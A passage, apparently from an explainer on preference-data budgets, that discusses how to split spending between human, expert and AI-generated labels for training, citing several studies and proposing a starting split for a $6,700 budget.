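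In the paper's budget example, a human label costs $0.50 and a guided AI label costs $0.05. At those prices, $50,000 would buy 100,000 human labels, or 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided AI labels. The researchers favor a mix like the second, but theirs also includes several million automatic checks that the budget wouldn't cover.

### Which pairs are worth a person's time?

The budget should first buy human labels for a random sample of pairs, because these show whether the AI labels are good enough to use and where they are biased. A sample of pairs that the AI probably mislabeled would make it look much worse than it is.

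After that, human labels are probably most valuable where the AI is likely to be wrong and one response is clearly better. Uncertainty alone is a poor guide because many uncertain pairs are close calls, and Tao and Li's results suggest that errors on those do little harm. The Skywork researchers discarded pairs when their annotators couldn't decide which response was better.

Expert labels cost more, so they need to pass a stricter test. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a budget between correct answers and cheaper human judgments of which AI answer is closer to correct. They prove that some correct answers are always necessary, and that the cheaper judgments are worth buying only if they add enough information for their price. Their method estimates statistics and doesn't train policies, but the same reasoning applies to preference labels. A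 lawyer's $16 judgment is worth buying for a legal question that ordinary annotators can't answer, but not for choosing the friendlier of two greetings.

For the $6,700 budget, a reasonable starting point would be 1,000 human labels on random pairs, 3,000 on pairs the AI labeler probably got wrong, and about 67,000 AI labels. These proportions are a guess, because no study has compared different splits at the same total cost and had people judge the resulting policies. If the random sample showed little bias in the AI labels, the developer could spend less on targeted human labels and more on AI labels. If it showed a large bias, the developer would probably want to try a better prompt or a different AI labeler first, since either could improve all 67,000 labels.
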